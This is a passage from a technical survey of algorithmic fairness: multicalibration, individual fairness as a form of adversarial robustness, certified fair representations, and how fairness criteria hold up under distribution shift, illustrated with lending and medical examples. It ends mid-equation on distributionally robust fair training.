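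Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested the idea by running multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. For simple neural networks on tabular data, the algorithms usually improved the worst group's calibration little or not at all, except mainly on a set of mortgage applications. They helped more with images and text, and reduced the worst group's calibration error from 0.07 to 0.02 on one set of tissue images. Ordinary recalibration, which ignores groups, was sometimes just as good. On toxic comments it lowered the worst group's error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the original multicalibration algorithm lowered it to 0.043.

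Hansen and colleagues also found a loss of accuracy that the theory leaves out. The algorithms need data that the model has not trained on. On the mortgage data, setting aside enough for the best calibration reduced accuracy by about two percentage points.

Tax and colleagues report larger benefits on similar tabular data. Their method reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for ordinary recalibration. But they started from logistic regression and checked a very large number of automatically generated groups. They also measured the strength of the statistical evidence for miscalibration, whereas Hansen and colleagues measured how large the miscalibration was. Statistical evidence grows stronger with the size of the dataset, so in a dataset of three million people, a gap can be statistically unmistakable and still too small to matter to a lender.

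In the mortality study, too, ordinary training produced most of the reduction in error. The plain random forest reduced the overall error from 10.10 points to 1.11, and the correction removed a further 0.59 points. The correction made more difference in some subgroups. Among women, for example, it reduced the error from 2.43 points to 0.90.

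## Is treating similar people alike a form of adversarial robustness?

Multicalibration protects ever smaller groups, and individual fairness goes further by comparing single people. In the definition of Dwork and colleagues, the difference between two people's predictions may not exceed the distance between the people, $D(M(x),M(x'))\le d(x,x')$. Adversarial robustness at an input $x_0$ is a similar condition:

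$$\lVert x'-x_0\rVert\le\delta\;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x_0).$$

Treating similar people alike and adversarial robustness both limit how far a prediction may move when the input changes. They differ mainly in how they measure that change. Suppose a loan model receives an applicant's income and race, with race coded as 0 or 1, and an attacker can alter each number by at most 0.1. A model that accepts everyone coded 0 and rejects everyone coded 1 is perfectly robust to this attacker, who can't turn a 0 into a 1. But it is extremely unfair, because race alone decides the outcome. A fair distance would count two applicants who differ only in race as identical, so the model would have to give them the same prediction.

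A model can also be fair without being robust. If a regulator counts applicants as similar only when they match in everything except race, a model that ignores race is fair, but a tiny change in income may still reverse its decision.

The conditions also differ in scope, because tests of adversarial robustness usually check the neighbourhood of particular inputs, whereas individual fairness needs a guarantee for every possible input, as *Fairify* (2022) points out. The wider scope severely restricts yes-or-no decisions. Under the statistical distance that Dwork and colleagues use, two fixed decisions are 0 apart if they are the same and 1 apart if they differ. The bank must therefore make the same decision for any two applicants less than 1 apart. If a chain of such pairs links the strongest applicant to the weakest, the bank has to approve everyone or no one. Dwork and colleagues avoid this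 by letting the model output probabilities, so that the chance of approval can fall from 1 to 0 in twenty steps of 0.05.

### From pairs of people to whole populations

Individual fairness limits the gap between groups only if the groups are similar. Let $S$ and $T$ be two populations, and pair their members so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. This minimum is the earthmover distance, a form of Wasserstein distance. Dwork and colleagues proved that, if no two people are more than 1 apart, it equals the largest difference in approval rates that any individually fair model can produce:

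$$\max_{M\text{ fair}}\;\big|P_S(\text{approve})-P_T(\text{approve})\big|=W_d(S,T).$$

If the bank can pair minority applicants with majority applicants at an average distance of 0.1, the two groups' approval rates differ by at most ten percentage points.

The theorem holds for any two populations, so $S$ and $T$ can also be the bank's customers before and after a distribution shift. If the new customers are 0.03 from the old ones on average, the approval rate of an individually fair model changes by at most three percentage points. The model's accuracy may change by more, since the theorem covers only its predictions.

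### Training against the worst comparable person

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending out identical CVs under different names. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, turned this kind of test into a training method, SenSR. It is adversarial training with a different distance:

$$d(x,x')^2=(x-x')^\top\Sigma\,(x-x'),$$

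where $\Sigma$ deletes the directions in the data that encode the protected attribute. Movement along those directions is free, and all other movement has a cost. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the sensitive directions. To predict income, the researchers trained a linear model to guess sex from the other features and used the direction along which its guess changes fastest, together with the recorded sex and race.
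2. For each training example, look for the comparable input on which the model does worst:
$$x_i^*=\arg\max_x\;\ell(f_\theta(x),y_i)-\lambda\,d(x_i,x)^2.$$
3. Raise the price of movement, $\lambda$, if the average squared distance moved exceeds a budget $\varepsilon$, and lower it if the average is below the budget.
4. Adjust the model to lower its loss on the moved examples, and return to step 2.

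This is distributionally robust optimisation over a Wasserstein ball, with the fair distance in place of the ordinary one. It differs from the original definition of individual fairness in two ways. SenSR compares predictions with the true labels, so a model that gives everyone the same prediction does badly even though it is individually fair. The budget also applies to the average movement, so the method can detect unfairness in aggregate but may miss a few badly treated individuals.

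The first experiment used a small neural network that classifies words as positive or negative. A person's name should not affect the result, but the network scored names common among white Americans as more positive than names common among African Americans. For SenSR, the researchers found 50 sensitive directions in a list of about 11,000 baby names. The list included only 32 of the 94 names in the test. The table shows the gaps in the network's raw scores between groups of names. The last column compares "Let's go get Italian food" with the same sentence about Mexican food.

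| Method | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Robust training with Euclidean distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Deleting the sensitive directions | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR with baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR with the test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

Ordinary robustness removed a little under half of the race gap, and SenSR removed 96% of it at the same accuracy. Robust training helped by itself, but the choice of distance accounted for most of the reduction. The last row shows the risk of choosing the distance too narrowly. When the researchers took the sensitive directions from the test names, the gaps between names almost vanished, but the cuisine gap was nearly five times as large as when they used the baby names.

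Improving fairness reduced accuracy more on the Adult income data. Yurochkin and colleagues swapped "husband" and "wife" in people's records and measured how often the prediction stayed the same. This share rose from 84.8% with ordinary training to 93.4% with SenSR, while balanced accuracy, which gives both income classes equal weight, fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. Deleting the sensitive directions raised the share to only 86.8%, even though changing the recorded sex or race then never changed a prediction. Adversarial debiasing narrowed the gaps between groups but lowered the share to 80.7%, so a method can improve fairness between groups while treating similar individuals less consistently.

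### Proofs of fair treatment

SenSR searches for the worst comparable input and may fail to find it. Researchers in adversarial robustness faced the same problem and developed certificates, which prove that no permitted change can alter a given prediction. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) applies these certificates to fairness by dividing the work among three parties.

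A regulator writes a rule that defines who is similar. For example, two people might be similar if all their categorical features except race match and no numerical feature differs by more than a set amount. The company that holds the data then trains a representation $\Phi$ that places similar people close together, and calculates for each person $x$ how far apart they can be:

$$\varepsilon(x)=\max_{x'\text{ similar to }x}\lVert\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\rVert_\infty.$$

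Finally, anyone who builds a classifier on $\Phi$ proves that it gives the same answer everywhere within $\varepsilon(x)$ of $\Phi(x)$. This step is ordinary adversarial robustness, and it doesn't require knowing the regulator's rule. Both calculations use mixed-integer linear programming. Each unit in the network either passes on its input or outputs zero, so a solver can represent it with a yes-or-no variable and find the exact maximum.

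With a rule that allowed small differences in numerical features, the share of people in the Adult test data who had a certificate rose from 59.0% to 97.8%, while accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.4%. With a stricter rule that also covered categorical features, the share on a German credit dataset rose from 68.0% to 95.5%, but accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.0%. On law school data, under the same rule, the share rose from 11.6% to only 28.9%. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to the low weight they gave fairness in training on that dataset. A person without a certificate may still be treated fairly, because the region around $\Phi(x)$ can include points that correspond to no similar person.

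Randomised smoothing is another borrowed tool. The developer adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's outputs. Two nearby inputs produce overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so their averages cannot differ much. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and outputs between 0 and 1, the smoothed model $g$ satisfies

$$|g(x)-g(x')|\le 0.4\,\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert}{\sigma},$$

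whatever the original model was. This is a Lipschitz condition at every point. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (2020) applies the technique to individual fairness. The noise has to fit the fair distance, so it spreads furthest along the features that should matter least. More noise makes the guarantee stronger but also blurs differences that the model needs.

These methods need a numerical definition of which people are similar, which is hard to give for photographs. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) used a generative model to describe the set of similar individuals, then combined adversarial training with smoothing to certify the result. *FairProof* (2024) lists several other techniques borrowed from robustness research, including standard network verifiers and gradient attacks adapted to search for unfair treatment.

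### Swapping words

Most research on certificates starts from a definition of fairness and uses robustness tools to meet it. *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) instead measures how methods designed only for robustness affect group fairness. These methods guarantee that replacing words with near-synonyms does not change a text classifier's answer. Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates an upper bound on the loss over all permitted replacements and trains the model to lower that bound. SAFER uses randomised smoothing, with random synonyms as the noise.

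One measure of equalised odds violations in toxicity detection adds up how far each group's true and false positive rates are from the overall rates. IBP reduced this total from 0.508 to 0.184 but also lowered AUC from 0.957 to 0.913. On a larger language model, SAFER reduced the total from 0.553 to 0.286 with no loss of AUC. Three methods designed for fairness barely helped, with totals between 0.491 and 0.525.

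These totals can mislead because a model that never flags anything also has a total of zero, a weakness that Pruksachatkun and colleagues acknowledge. Under IBP, the false-positive part of the total fell from 0.197 to 0.005, possibly in part because the model flagged fewer comments from every group.

Results were weaker on a dataset of biographies, where the task is to predict a person's occupation. IBP reduced the gap in true positive rates only from 0.131 to 0.127. Adding swaps such as "he" for "she" to the permitted replacements lowered it to 0.104, about the same as the best fairness method alone. On the toxicity task, the same swaps gave a result of 0.237, worse than plain IBP, probably because they covered only men and women, while the toxicity test also covered non-binary people and sexual orientation. The benefit again depended on which changes the developer treated as irrelevant.

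### Does individual fairness help with new populations?

In *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues worked out when individual fairness improves accuracy under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Suppose a model predicts people's occupations from their biographies, and most of the attorneys in its training data are men. The model may learn to treat male pronouns as a sign of the profession and then fail on a population with more female attorneys. If the developer requires similar predictions for biographies that differ only in names and pronouns, what the model learns about male attorneys also applies to female ones.

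To make this precise, let $f_0(x)$ be the true average outcome for input $x$. Let $T$ move each person to a comparable position, with an average movement of at most $\varepsilon$, and let $R(f)$ be the largest average squared change in $f$ that any such $T$ can cause. The model's error at the new position has three sources: its error at the old position, the change in its prediction, and the change in the true outcome. Combining them gives a bound for every population $Q$ that such movements can produce from the training population $P$:

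$$\mathbb E_Q\big[(f-f_0)^2\big]\le4\Big(\mathbb E_P\big[(f-f_0)^2\big]+R(f)+R(f_0)\Big).$$

Training can reduce the first two terms if some available model is both accurate and fair, but it cannot change the third, $R(f_0)$. That term is small only if people who are similar under the distance measure also have similar outcomes. If a medical model has to ignore sex when predicting a disease that mainly affects women, $R(f_0)$ is large and the guarantee is useless.

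The researchers tested four individual fairness methods on biographies. For each occupation, they took the lower of the accuracies for men and women, then averaged these figures. Ordinary training reached 77.9%. SenSR and a related method, SenSeI, reached 80.2%, and a method that trains on pairs of texts with swapped identity words reached 79.9%. The fourth method, GLIF, links similar people in the old and new populations and penalises differences between their predictions. It reached 77.6%, no better than ordinary training. The theory provides a guarantee for SenSeI and GLIF, but only SenSeI improved the result.

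### Do methods for new populations help with individual fairness?

Mukherjee and colleagues also studied the opposite direction, using domain adaptation methods that make two populations look alike to the model. They treated men as one population and women as the other, and assumed that a person's features have the form

$$X=AU+bZ+\text{noise},$$

where $U$ contains the relevant qualities, $Z$ is 1 for one sex and 0 for the other, and $U$, $Z$ and the noise are independent. If a linear representation $\Phi X$ has the same distribution for both sexes, then $\Phi b=0$. This follows because the two distributions are copies of each other shifted by $\Phi b$, and a distribution can match a shifted copy of itself only if the shift is zero. The representation therefore ignores sex, and two people with the same relevant qualities look the same to the model, apart from noise.

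This result depends on the independence assumption. If the average value of $U$ differs by $m$ between the groups, matching the distributions requires $\Phi(Am+b)=0$, which no longer implies $\Phi b=0$. For example, if majority applicants earn 10,000 more on average than minority applicants, a bank can match the distributions by subtracting 10,000 from every majority income. The model then receives an income of 30,000 for a majority applicant who earns 40,000, but 40,000 for a minority applicant who earns the same amount. This achieves demographic parity by violating individual fairness, at least if people with equal incomes count as similar.

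In experiments on biographies and toxic comments, the researchers changed names, pronouns or identity words and counted how many predictions stayed the same. The best domain adaptation method, which minimises a Wasserstein distance between the representations of two populations, was more consistent than ordinary training and kept good accuracy. Domain adaptation methods have the advantage that the developer only has to divide the data into two populations, without defining a distance between people. However, none of them matched the consistency of SenSeI, which kept 97.7% of predictions unchanged on biographies and 77.3% on toxic comments. SenSeI's consistency on toxic comments came with lower balanced accuracy, at 79.1% compared with 80.7% for ordinary training.

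### Who decides who is similar?

People disagree about whether two borrowers are alike, but rarely about whether a slightly altered photograph still shows a cat, so the usual distances in adversarial robustness raise few ethical questions. The bank that subtracts 10,000 from majority incomes could argue that it has compared people correctly, because minority applicants had fewer opportunities to earn. Dwork and colleagues discuss adjusting the distance in this way as a form of affirmative action, which treats the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of the other group. The mathematics works with either distance and provides no basis for choosing between them.

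A poorly chosen distance can allow discrimination under the definition. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which a minority makes up 10% of the population and the distance divides everyone into people with high and low credit scores. The low-score cluster contains 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority. Because the two clusters are far apart, an advertiser may treat them completely differently. It can show a hostile advertisement to everyone with a low score, driving away nearly the whole minority, and still treat similar people alike.

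Dwork and colleagues want the distance to be public and open to revision. They suggest that machine learning could help estimate distances within a group, while comparisons between groups may need human judgement. But experts can compare only a limited number of pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that such a sample cannot guarantee fairness for every pair, and aims for a weaker guarantee. When the distance is learned from data instead, Yurochkin and colleagues' bound on how well fairness carries over to new people includes a term for errors in that distance, which more training data does not reduce unless the distance itself improves. Ruoss and colleagues add that even a careful regulator may write biases into the rule without noticing.

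### Audits that depend on small changes

Auditors often have no agreed way to measure how similar two people are, so they compare each person's prediction with those of their nearest neighbours in the data. Binita Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, examined what happens to such an audit when the features change slightly, for example because of measurement noise or different preprocessing, while the model's predictions stay fixed. A person's nearest neighbours can change, which can ,in turn, change the audit's verdict on the model.

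The result is stable for people whose neighbours are clearly closer than everyone else. Let $\gamma$ be the distance to the nearest non-neighbour minus the distance to the furthest neighbour. If every point moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the distance between any two points changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, so $\gamma$ shrinks by at most $4\varepsilon$ and the neighbours stay the same whenever $\gamma>4\varepsilon$. If an applicant's tenth neighbour is 0.50 away and the eleventh is 0.54 away, the guarantee covers only movements smaller than 0.01. If the audit averages over ten neighbours, replacing one of them can change the applicant's score, which runs from 0 to 1, by at most 0.1. The score can change much more if the audit reports only the worst neighbour.

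Maity tested this on Adult, COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset. COMPAS had the least stable neighbourhoods, which is a concern because fairness researchers use it so often. The perturbations were random, so a company that chose its preprocessing to pass an audit might be able to change the result more. Stability is also no evidence that the neighbours are the right people to compare. An audit could consistently compare minority applicants only with one another and never detect a difference between groups.

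### Are stable predictions more accurate?

*On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak, 2025) tests Bayesian networks, which represent how features depend on one another, on fourteen datasets. For each person, the researchers tried every combination of values for the protected attributes and recorded the largest change in the predicted probability. Predictions that changed less were more often correct. On eight of the datasets the networks had not used the protected attributes, so the researchers forced them to and found the same pattern, though it was weaker where the models predicted poorly.

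Antonucci and colleagues describe their results as purely correlational, so the results don't show that making a prediction more stable makes it more accurate. The same correlation would appear even if sex had the same influence on everyone. Suppose changing someone's recorded sex always raises the predicted log-odds of a high income by 1. A prediction of 50% then rises to 73%, but a prediction of 95% rises only to 98%. Uncertain predictions are therefore easier to move, and they are also more often wrong.

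Antonucci and colleagues suggest using an ordinary model for people whose predictions are stable and a fairness-constrained model for the rest. This would limit any loss of accuracy to cases where the protected attribute makes a difference. But a person's prediction can be stable when their recorded race changes and still depend on their postcode, so the developer would again have to decide which features count as protected.

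## Does a model that is fair in training stay fair and accurate when the population changes?

Fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy on people like those in the training data. But if those data misrepresent the people the model will serve, a constraint can raise accuracy in use, because it makes the model fit an underrepresented group better. Maity and colleagues worked out when this happens for risk parity, again assuming that each group's average loss stays the same when the groups' proportions change.

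Let $m$ be the majority's share of the new population. Ordinary training produces a model with loss $R_1$ in the majority and a higher loss $R_0$ in the minority, while training under risk parity produces a model with loss $c$ in both. Parity lowers the overall loss when $c<mR_1+(1-m)R_0$, which means

$$m<\frac{R_0-c}{R_0-R_1}.$$

For the 5/25 and 15/15 loan models, the right side is $(25-15)/(25-5)$, or 50%. The majority made up 90% of the bank's original applicants, so its share would have to fall below half before the 15/15 model made fewer errors overall. If the majority's share fell to 70%, the 5/25 model would err on 11% of applicants and the 15/15 model on 15%.

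The threshold depends on the error rate that parity requires. If the bank could achieve parity at an error rate of 10%, the constraint would lower overall error relative to ordinary training whenever the majority's share was below 75%. But the theorem compares parity only with ordinary training. The model from worst-group training, with error rates of 12% and 14%, is still more accurate than the parity model with 15% for both groups, whatever each group's share of the population.

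### When fair training finds the best model

Maity and colleagues also asked when training with a fairness constraint produces the best available model for the new population. Training can select that model only if it satisfies the constraint, but an example with equalised odds shows that training may still select a different one.

Suppose the two groups each make up half of the people who repay and half of the people who default. Only 20% of people in the bank's training data repaid, but 80% of real applicants will. The bank can choose among three models.

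| Model | Reliable applicants refused (majority / minority) | Defaulters approved (majority / minority) | Error in training data | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% / 10% | 30% / 30% | 26% | 14% |
| Strict | 30% / 30% | 10% / 10% | 14% | 26% |
| Uneven | 15% / 25% | 5% / 15% | 12% | 18% |

Ordinary training picks the uneven model. Equalised odds rules that model out, so the bank picks the strict model, which has a lower training error than the lenient one. The constraint raises the error in use from 18% to 26%, even though the lenient model also satisfies equalised odds and is the best of the three for real applicants.

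The problem is the frequency of repayment. If a model satisfies equalised odds and errs on a fraction $u_y$ of the people with label $y$ in every group, its average error is

$$\sum_y P(Y=y)\,u_y.$$

This formula does not depend on the groups. As long as the overall label frequencies are right, fair models rank in the same order in training and in use, however badly the training data misrepresent the group proportions within each label. If the best model is fair, training under equalised odds then finds it. Under risk parity, a fair model's average loss does not depend on group proportions, so any change in them is harmless. The full theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition, which also allows changes in label frequencies that are too small to alter which fair model is best.

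Real sampling errors often affect groups and labels together. Maity and colleagues describe a process that discards some positive examples from a disadvantaged group, which also lowers the overall share of positive examples. A developer who knows the true share could restore it by reweighting the examples, and rely on the fairness constraint to correct the imbalance between groups.

Maity and colleagues trained models on unbalanced data and tested them on populations where the groups were equally common and the label frequencies were unchanged. In a simulation, they varied the minority's share of the training data from 2% to 50%, and the fair model's accuracy on the balanced population hardly changed. When the share was 2%, the ordinary model misclassified every minority member with a negative label, and these members made up a quarter of the test population.

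The effects on real data were smaller. On COMPAS, with four groups defined by race and sex, equalised odds raised accuracy from 63.4% to 65.2% on the balanced population but lowered it from 66.8% to 66.0% on people distributed like the training data. On Adult, accuracy rose by 0.4 points on the balanced population and fell by 0.4 points on the original one. The test populations were designed to fit the paper's theorem, so these results don't show how often real changes in population will fit it.

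### When the label causes the input

A developer who relies on this theory needs some reason to think that each model's loss will stay the same within each combination of group and label, and knowing what causes what can provide one. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) studies tasks in which the label and the protected attribute both affect the input. For example, pneumonia and the patient's sex both affect how a chest X-ray looks. The two may be correlated in one hospital's data and not in another's, but women with pneumonia should have the same kinds of X-ray at both hospitals.

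Makar and D'Amour call a model risk-invariant if its average loss is the same in every population in some family. Their family keeps the overall frequency of the label and the appearance of the inputs given label and group, and lets the link between group and label vary freely. Let $R_{ay}$ be the model's average loss among people in group $a$ with label $y$. The overall loss is

$$R=\sum_y P(Y=y)\sum_a P(A=a\mid Y=y)\,R_{ay}.$$

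Under equalised odds, the model's outputs have the same distribution in every group once we fix the label, so $R_{ay}$ equals some $R_y$ for every $a$. The inner weights add up to 1, which leaves

$$R=\sum_y P(Y=y)\,R_y.$$

Nothing in this expression depends on the link between group and label, so the loss is constant across the family.

For yes-or-no decisions judged by their error rate, risk invariance also implies equalised odds. If two groups have different error rates for some label, the average error changes when the proportions of the groups within that label change. The average therefore stays constant only if the groups have equal error rates for each label, which is equalised odds. The fairness goal and the robustness goal are equivalent here, at least for this family of populations. With graded scores, risk invariance no longer implies equalised odds, because two groups can have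 the same average loss but different distributions of scores.

A coin toss is also risk-invariant, so the developer still needs to find a good model in this class. Makar and D'Amour assume that the X-ray contains some information $X^*$ that carries all the effects of the disease, that sex does not influence, and that a model can extract from the image. The best risk-invariant model is then $f^*(X)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X^*]$, for three reasons:

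1. Men and women with the same diagnosis have the same distribution of $X^*$. The model $f^*$ therefore satisfies equalised odds, and its risk is constant.
2. In a population where sex and pneumonia are unrelated, knowing the patient's sex does not help with the diagnosis. $X^*$ contains everything useful, so no model has a lower loss there than $f^*$.
3. Any other risk-invariant model has the same loss everywhere as it has in that population. It cannot beat $f^*$ there, so it cannot beat it anywhere in the family.

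An ordinary model can outperform $f^*$ on the training population by using sex as a clue. Accuracy and fairness therefore conflict within the training population, but not among models that must keep a constant loss across the family. The argument fails if the disease looks different in different groups. Makar and D'Amour's example is heart conditions, which appear very differently on the electrocardiograms of children and adults.

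Demographic parity conflicts with this kind of robustness. The average score that $f^*$ gives to a group is

$$\mathbb E[f^*\mid A=a]=\sum_y\mathbb E[f^*\mid Y=y]\,P(Y=y\mid A=a),$$

which differs between groups whenever the disease is more common in one of them. In the training data for the experiment that Makar and D'Amour ran, about 79% of the women and 5% of the men had pneumonia. If $f^*$ gave sick patients an average score of 0.7 and healthy ones 0.1, the averages would be 0.58 for women and 0.13 for men. To equalise them, a model would have to adjust its scores according to signs of the patient's sex, and its loss would then depend on how sex and disease are related.

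### The X-ray experiment

Makar and D'Amour used 21,232 X-ray studies from CheXpert, a public dataset, that showed either pneumonia or no abnormality. They removed healthy women from the training data until women made up 90% of the pneumonia cases and men 90% of the healthy cases. They then tested four networks on populations where these shares ranged from 10% to 95%.

One network had ordinary training. The others had a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy, which looks for the function, within some class, whose average differs most between two distributions. The penalties covered different things:

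- A direct penalty for equalised odds compared the network's internal representations of men and women separately within each diagnosis.
- A penalty for demographic parity compared all the men with all the women.
- A penalty from robustness research also compared all the men with all the women, but first weighted each image by $P(y)P(a)/P(y,a)$ to imitate a population in which sex and pneumonia are unrelated. A man with pneumonia received a weight of 6.6 and a healthy man 0.73.

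The ordinary network was the most accurate on patients like those in training, but its accuracy fell quickly when the link between sex and disease weakened or reversed. The weighted penalty gave the most stable loss and the smallest violations of equalised odds, better on both than the penalty designed for equalised odds, though it was less accurate on patients like those in training. The demographic parity penalty gave a smaller gap in average scores than the weighted penalty but a less stable loss, and the network trained with it learned to use sex in the opposite direction.

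Makar and D'Amour attribute the weakness of the direct penalty to small samples. The network trained on 64 images at a time, and on average only about two came from men with pneumonia, which is too few to estimate a distribution well. The weighted penalty pools the diagnoses, but its large weights can make training unstable if the data are very skewed. Makar and D'Amour suggest checking whether the direct penalty has similar values on training and validation data, and considering the weighted version if it doesn't. They tested this on only one dataset, with a correlation they created.

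### When the inputs cause the label

In lending, by contrast, the inputs cause the label, since income and debts influence whether someone repays. For tasks like this, Makar and D'Amour point to a 2021 paper by Victor Veitch and colleagues on counterfactual invariance. A model is counterfactually invariant if its prediction for a person would be the same had the person's protected attribute, and everything it influences, been different. When the label causes the input, counterfactual invariance implies equalised odds. In some settings where the attribute influences the inputs and the inputs cause the label, the best counterfactually invariant model is compatible with demographic parity instead.

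Suppose all of a bank's majority applicants are wealthy, none of its minority applicants are, and half of each group is careful with money. Wealthy people always repay, while others repay only if they are careful. Group membership influences wealth but not carefulness, so a counterfactually invariant model can use only carefulness. If the bank approves only the careful applicants, it approves 50% of each group and satisfies demographic parity. But among people who would repay, it approves 50% of the majority and 100% of the minority, so it violates equalised odds.

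A developer therefore can't tell from the matching equations in the two fields which fairness criterion will make a model robust. It may be equalised odds for an X-ray classifier and demographic parity for some lending models. Counterfactual invariance also requires the developer to say how someone's X-ray would look if they had been of the other sex. Makar and D'Amour use risk invariance partly because it doesn't require this.

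### Why fairness failed to carry over in two medical settings

The theorems so far assume that only one part of the data changes. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) examined two real changes of setting and found that several parts changed at once.

A fixed model turns the same inputs into the same outputs, so its gap in equalised odds stays the same if $P(X\mid Y,A)$ does, and its gap in demographic parity stays the same if $P(X\mid A)$ does. To check such conditions, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal diagram and tested the variables one at a time. For each variable, they weighted the old and new data so that its causes had the same distribution in both, then tested whether the variable's own distribution still differed.

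Their first model identifies skin conditions from photographs and patient information. They trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They measured how often the model's top three guesses included the correct condition. The largest gap between age groups grew from 1.05 percentage points in the US to 12.86 in Colombia.

The Colombian patients were older than the US patients, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Neither requirement for fairness to carry over was met. After adjustment for age and sex, the frequencies of three skin conditions still differed significantly between the two countries. So did the images of patients with the same age, sex and skin condition. For one common skin growth in women over 65, for example, the median number of photographs per case was three in the US and five in Colombia.

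The second model uses data from a patient's first day in intensive care to predict whether the patient will stay more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units in the same hospital system. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 to 2.7 points. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both kinds of unit, but the age groups with lower accuracy were not the same. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups with lower accuracy in the general units and among those with higher accuracy in the cardiac units.

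The researchers then adjusted the model's outputs to satisfy equalised odds between age groups in the general units. This almost eliminated the violation there and shrank the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the violation from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. An adjustment for demographic parity did not help in the cardiac units either.

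Patients in the cardiac units differed in age, sex, medical history and treatment. The likely common cause is the reason for admission, which influences all of these but was not available to the model. The adjustment corrected errors specific to one mix of admission reasons, and it made results worse when the mix changed.

Few methods address such combinations of shifts. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, lists 26 approaches to keeping models fair under distribution shift, and 19 of them deal with only one kind of shift. Schrouff and colleagues considered a method that keeps only the features for which fairness provably carries over, but it would have left the intensive-care model with no features. They recommend collecting some data early from the places where the model will be used. Their tests need enough of these data, because a test on a small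 sample can easily miss a real difference.

### How large can a fairness gap become?

A developer who can't guarantee that a model will stay fair when the population changes may still be able to limit how much fairness it can lose. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives such limits from the size of the change in each group.

Under covariate shift, let $\omega_g(x)=p_{\text{new}}(x\mid g)/p_{\text{old}}(x\mid g)$ be the weight that turns the old members of group $g$ into the new ones. These weights average 1, so the group's approval rate changes by the covariance between the weights and the model's decisions. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If the old approval rate is $\beta_g$, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no decision is $\sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)}$, and the gap between two groups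 satisfies

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}}\le\text{gap}_{\text{old}}+\sum_g\sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)\,\mathrm{Var}(\omega_g)}.$$

Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants in each of two groups, and the weights have a standard deviation of 0.2. Each approval rate can move by up to 9.8 points, so the gap can reach 19.6 points if the rates move in opposite directions. If both rates rise by similar amounts, the gap stays far below that bound.

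Under label shift, equalised odds is unaffected, because people with a given label look the same as before. Demographic parity can still fail. A group's approval rate is $Q_g\beta_g^++(1-Q_g)\beta_g^-$, where $Q_g$ is the share of the group that would repay, and $\beta_g^+$ and $\beta_g^-$ are the approval rates among those who would and would not. If $Q_g$ changes by at most $B_g$, the gap between two groups grows by at most

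$$\sum_g B_g\,\big|\beta_g^+-\beta_g^-\big|.$$

If a bank approves 80% of reliable applicants and 10% of the others, a ten-point rise in one group's repayment rate widens the gap between the groups' approval rates by up to seven points. A more accurate model has a larger difference between its approval rates for reliable applicants ($\beta_g^+$) and for the others ($\beta_g^-$), so its demographic parity is more sensitive to changes in repayment.

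Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on income predictions for men and women, using about 1.6 million US census records. Differences between states mostly resembled covariate shift, and changes within states from 2014 to 2018 mostly resembled label shift. The label-shift bound exceeded the actual growth of the gap over time, as an upper bound should, and was of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the covariate-shift bound for demographic parity was useful only for some approval thresholds. When both kinds of shift occur, as they did in the medical settings, a developer can't add the two bounds without more information about the changes.

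Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*, calculate a worst case for a particular model and dataset. They look for the largest gap in approval rates among reliable applicants over all populations within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the test data. If the auditor trusts the recorded groups and labels, the answer is the present gap plus

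$$\max_{0\le z_i\le1}\Big\{\frac1N\sum_i c_iz_i:\ \frac1N\sum_i d_iz_i\le\rho\Big\}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from person $i$ to the point where the decision flips, $c_i/N$ is how much flipping it would widen the gap, and $z_i$ is the fraction of that person's weight that is moved. The auditor can solve this by flipping decisions in descending order of $c_i/d_i$ until the budget $\rho$ runs out.

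A single decision affects a small group's approval rate more than a large group's. If the bank has 50 reliable minority applicants and 720 reliable majority applicants, flipping one decision changes the minority's approval rate by 2 percentage points and the majority's by 0.14. Whether the model passes the audit can therefore depend on a few minority applicants close to the threshold.

### Training for fairness in the worst case

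A developer can also build the worst case into training. Taskesen and colleagues minimise

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q_\rho}\Big(\mathbb E_Q[\ell]+\eta\,U(Q,\theta)\Big),$$

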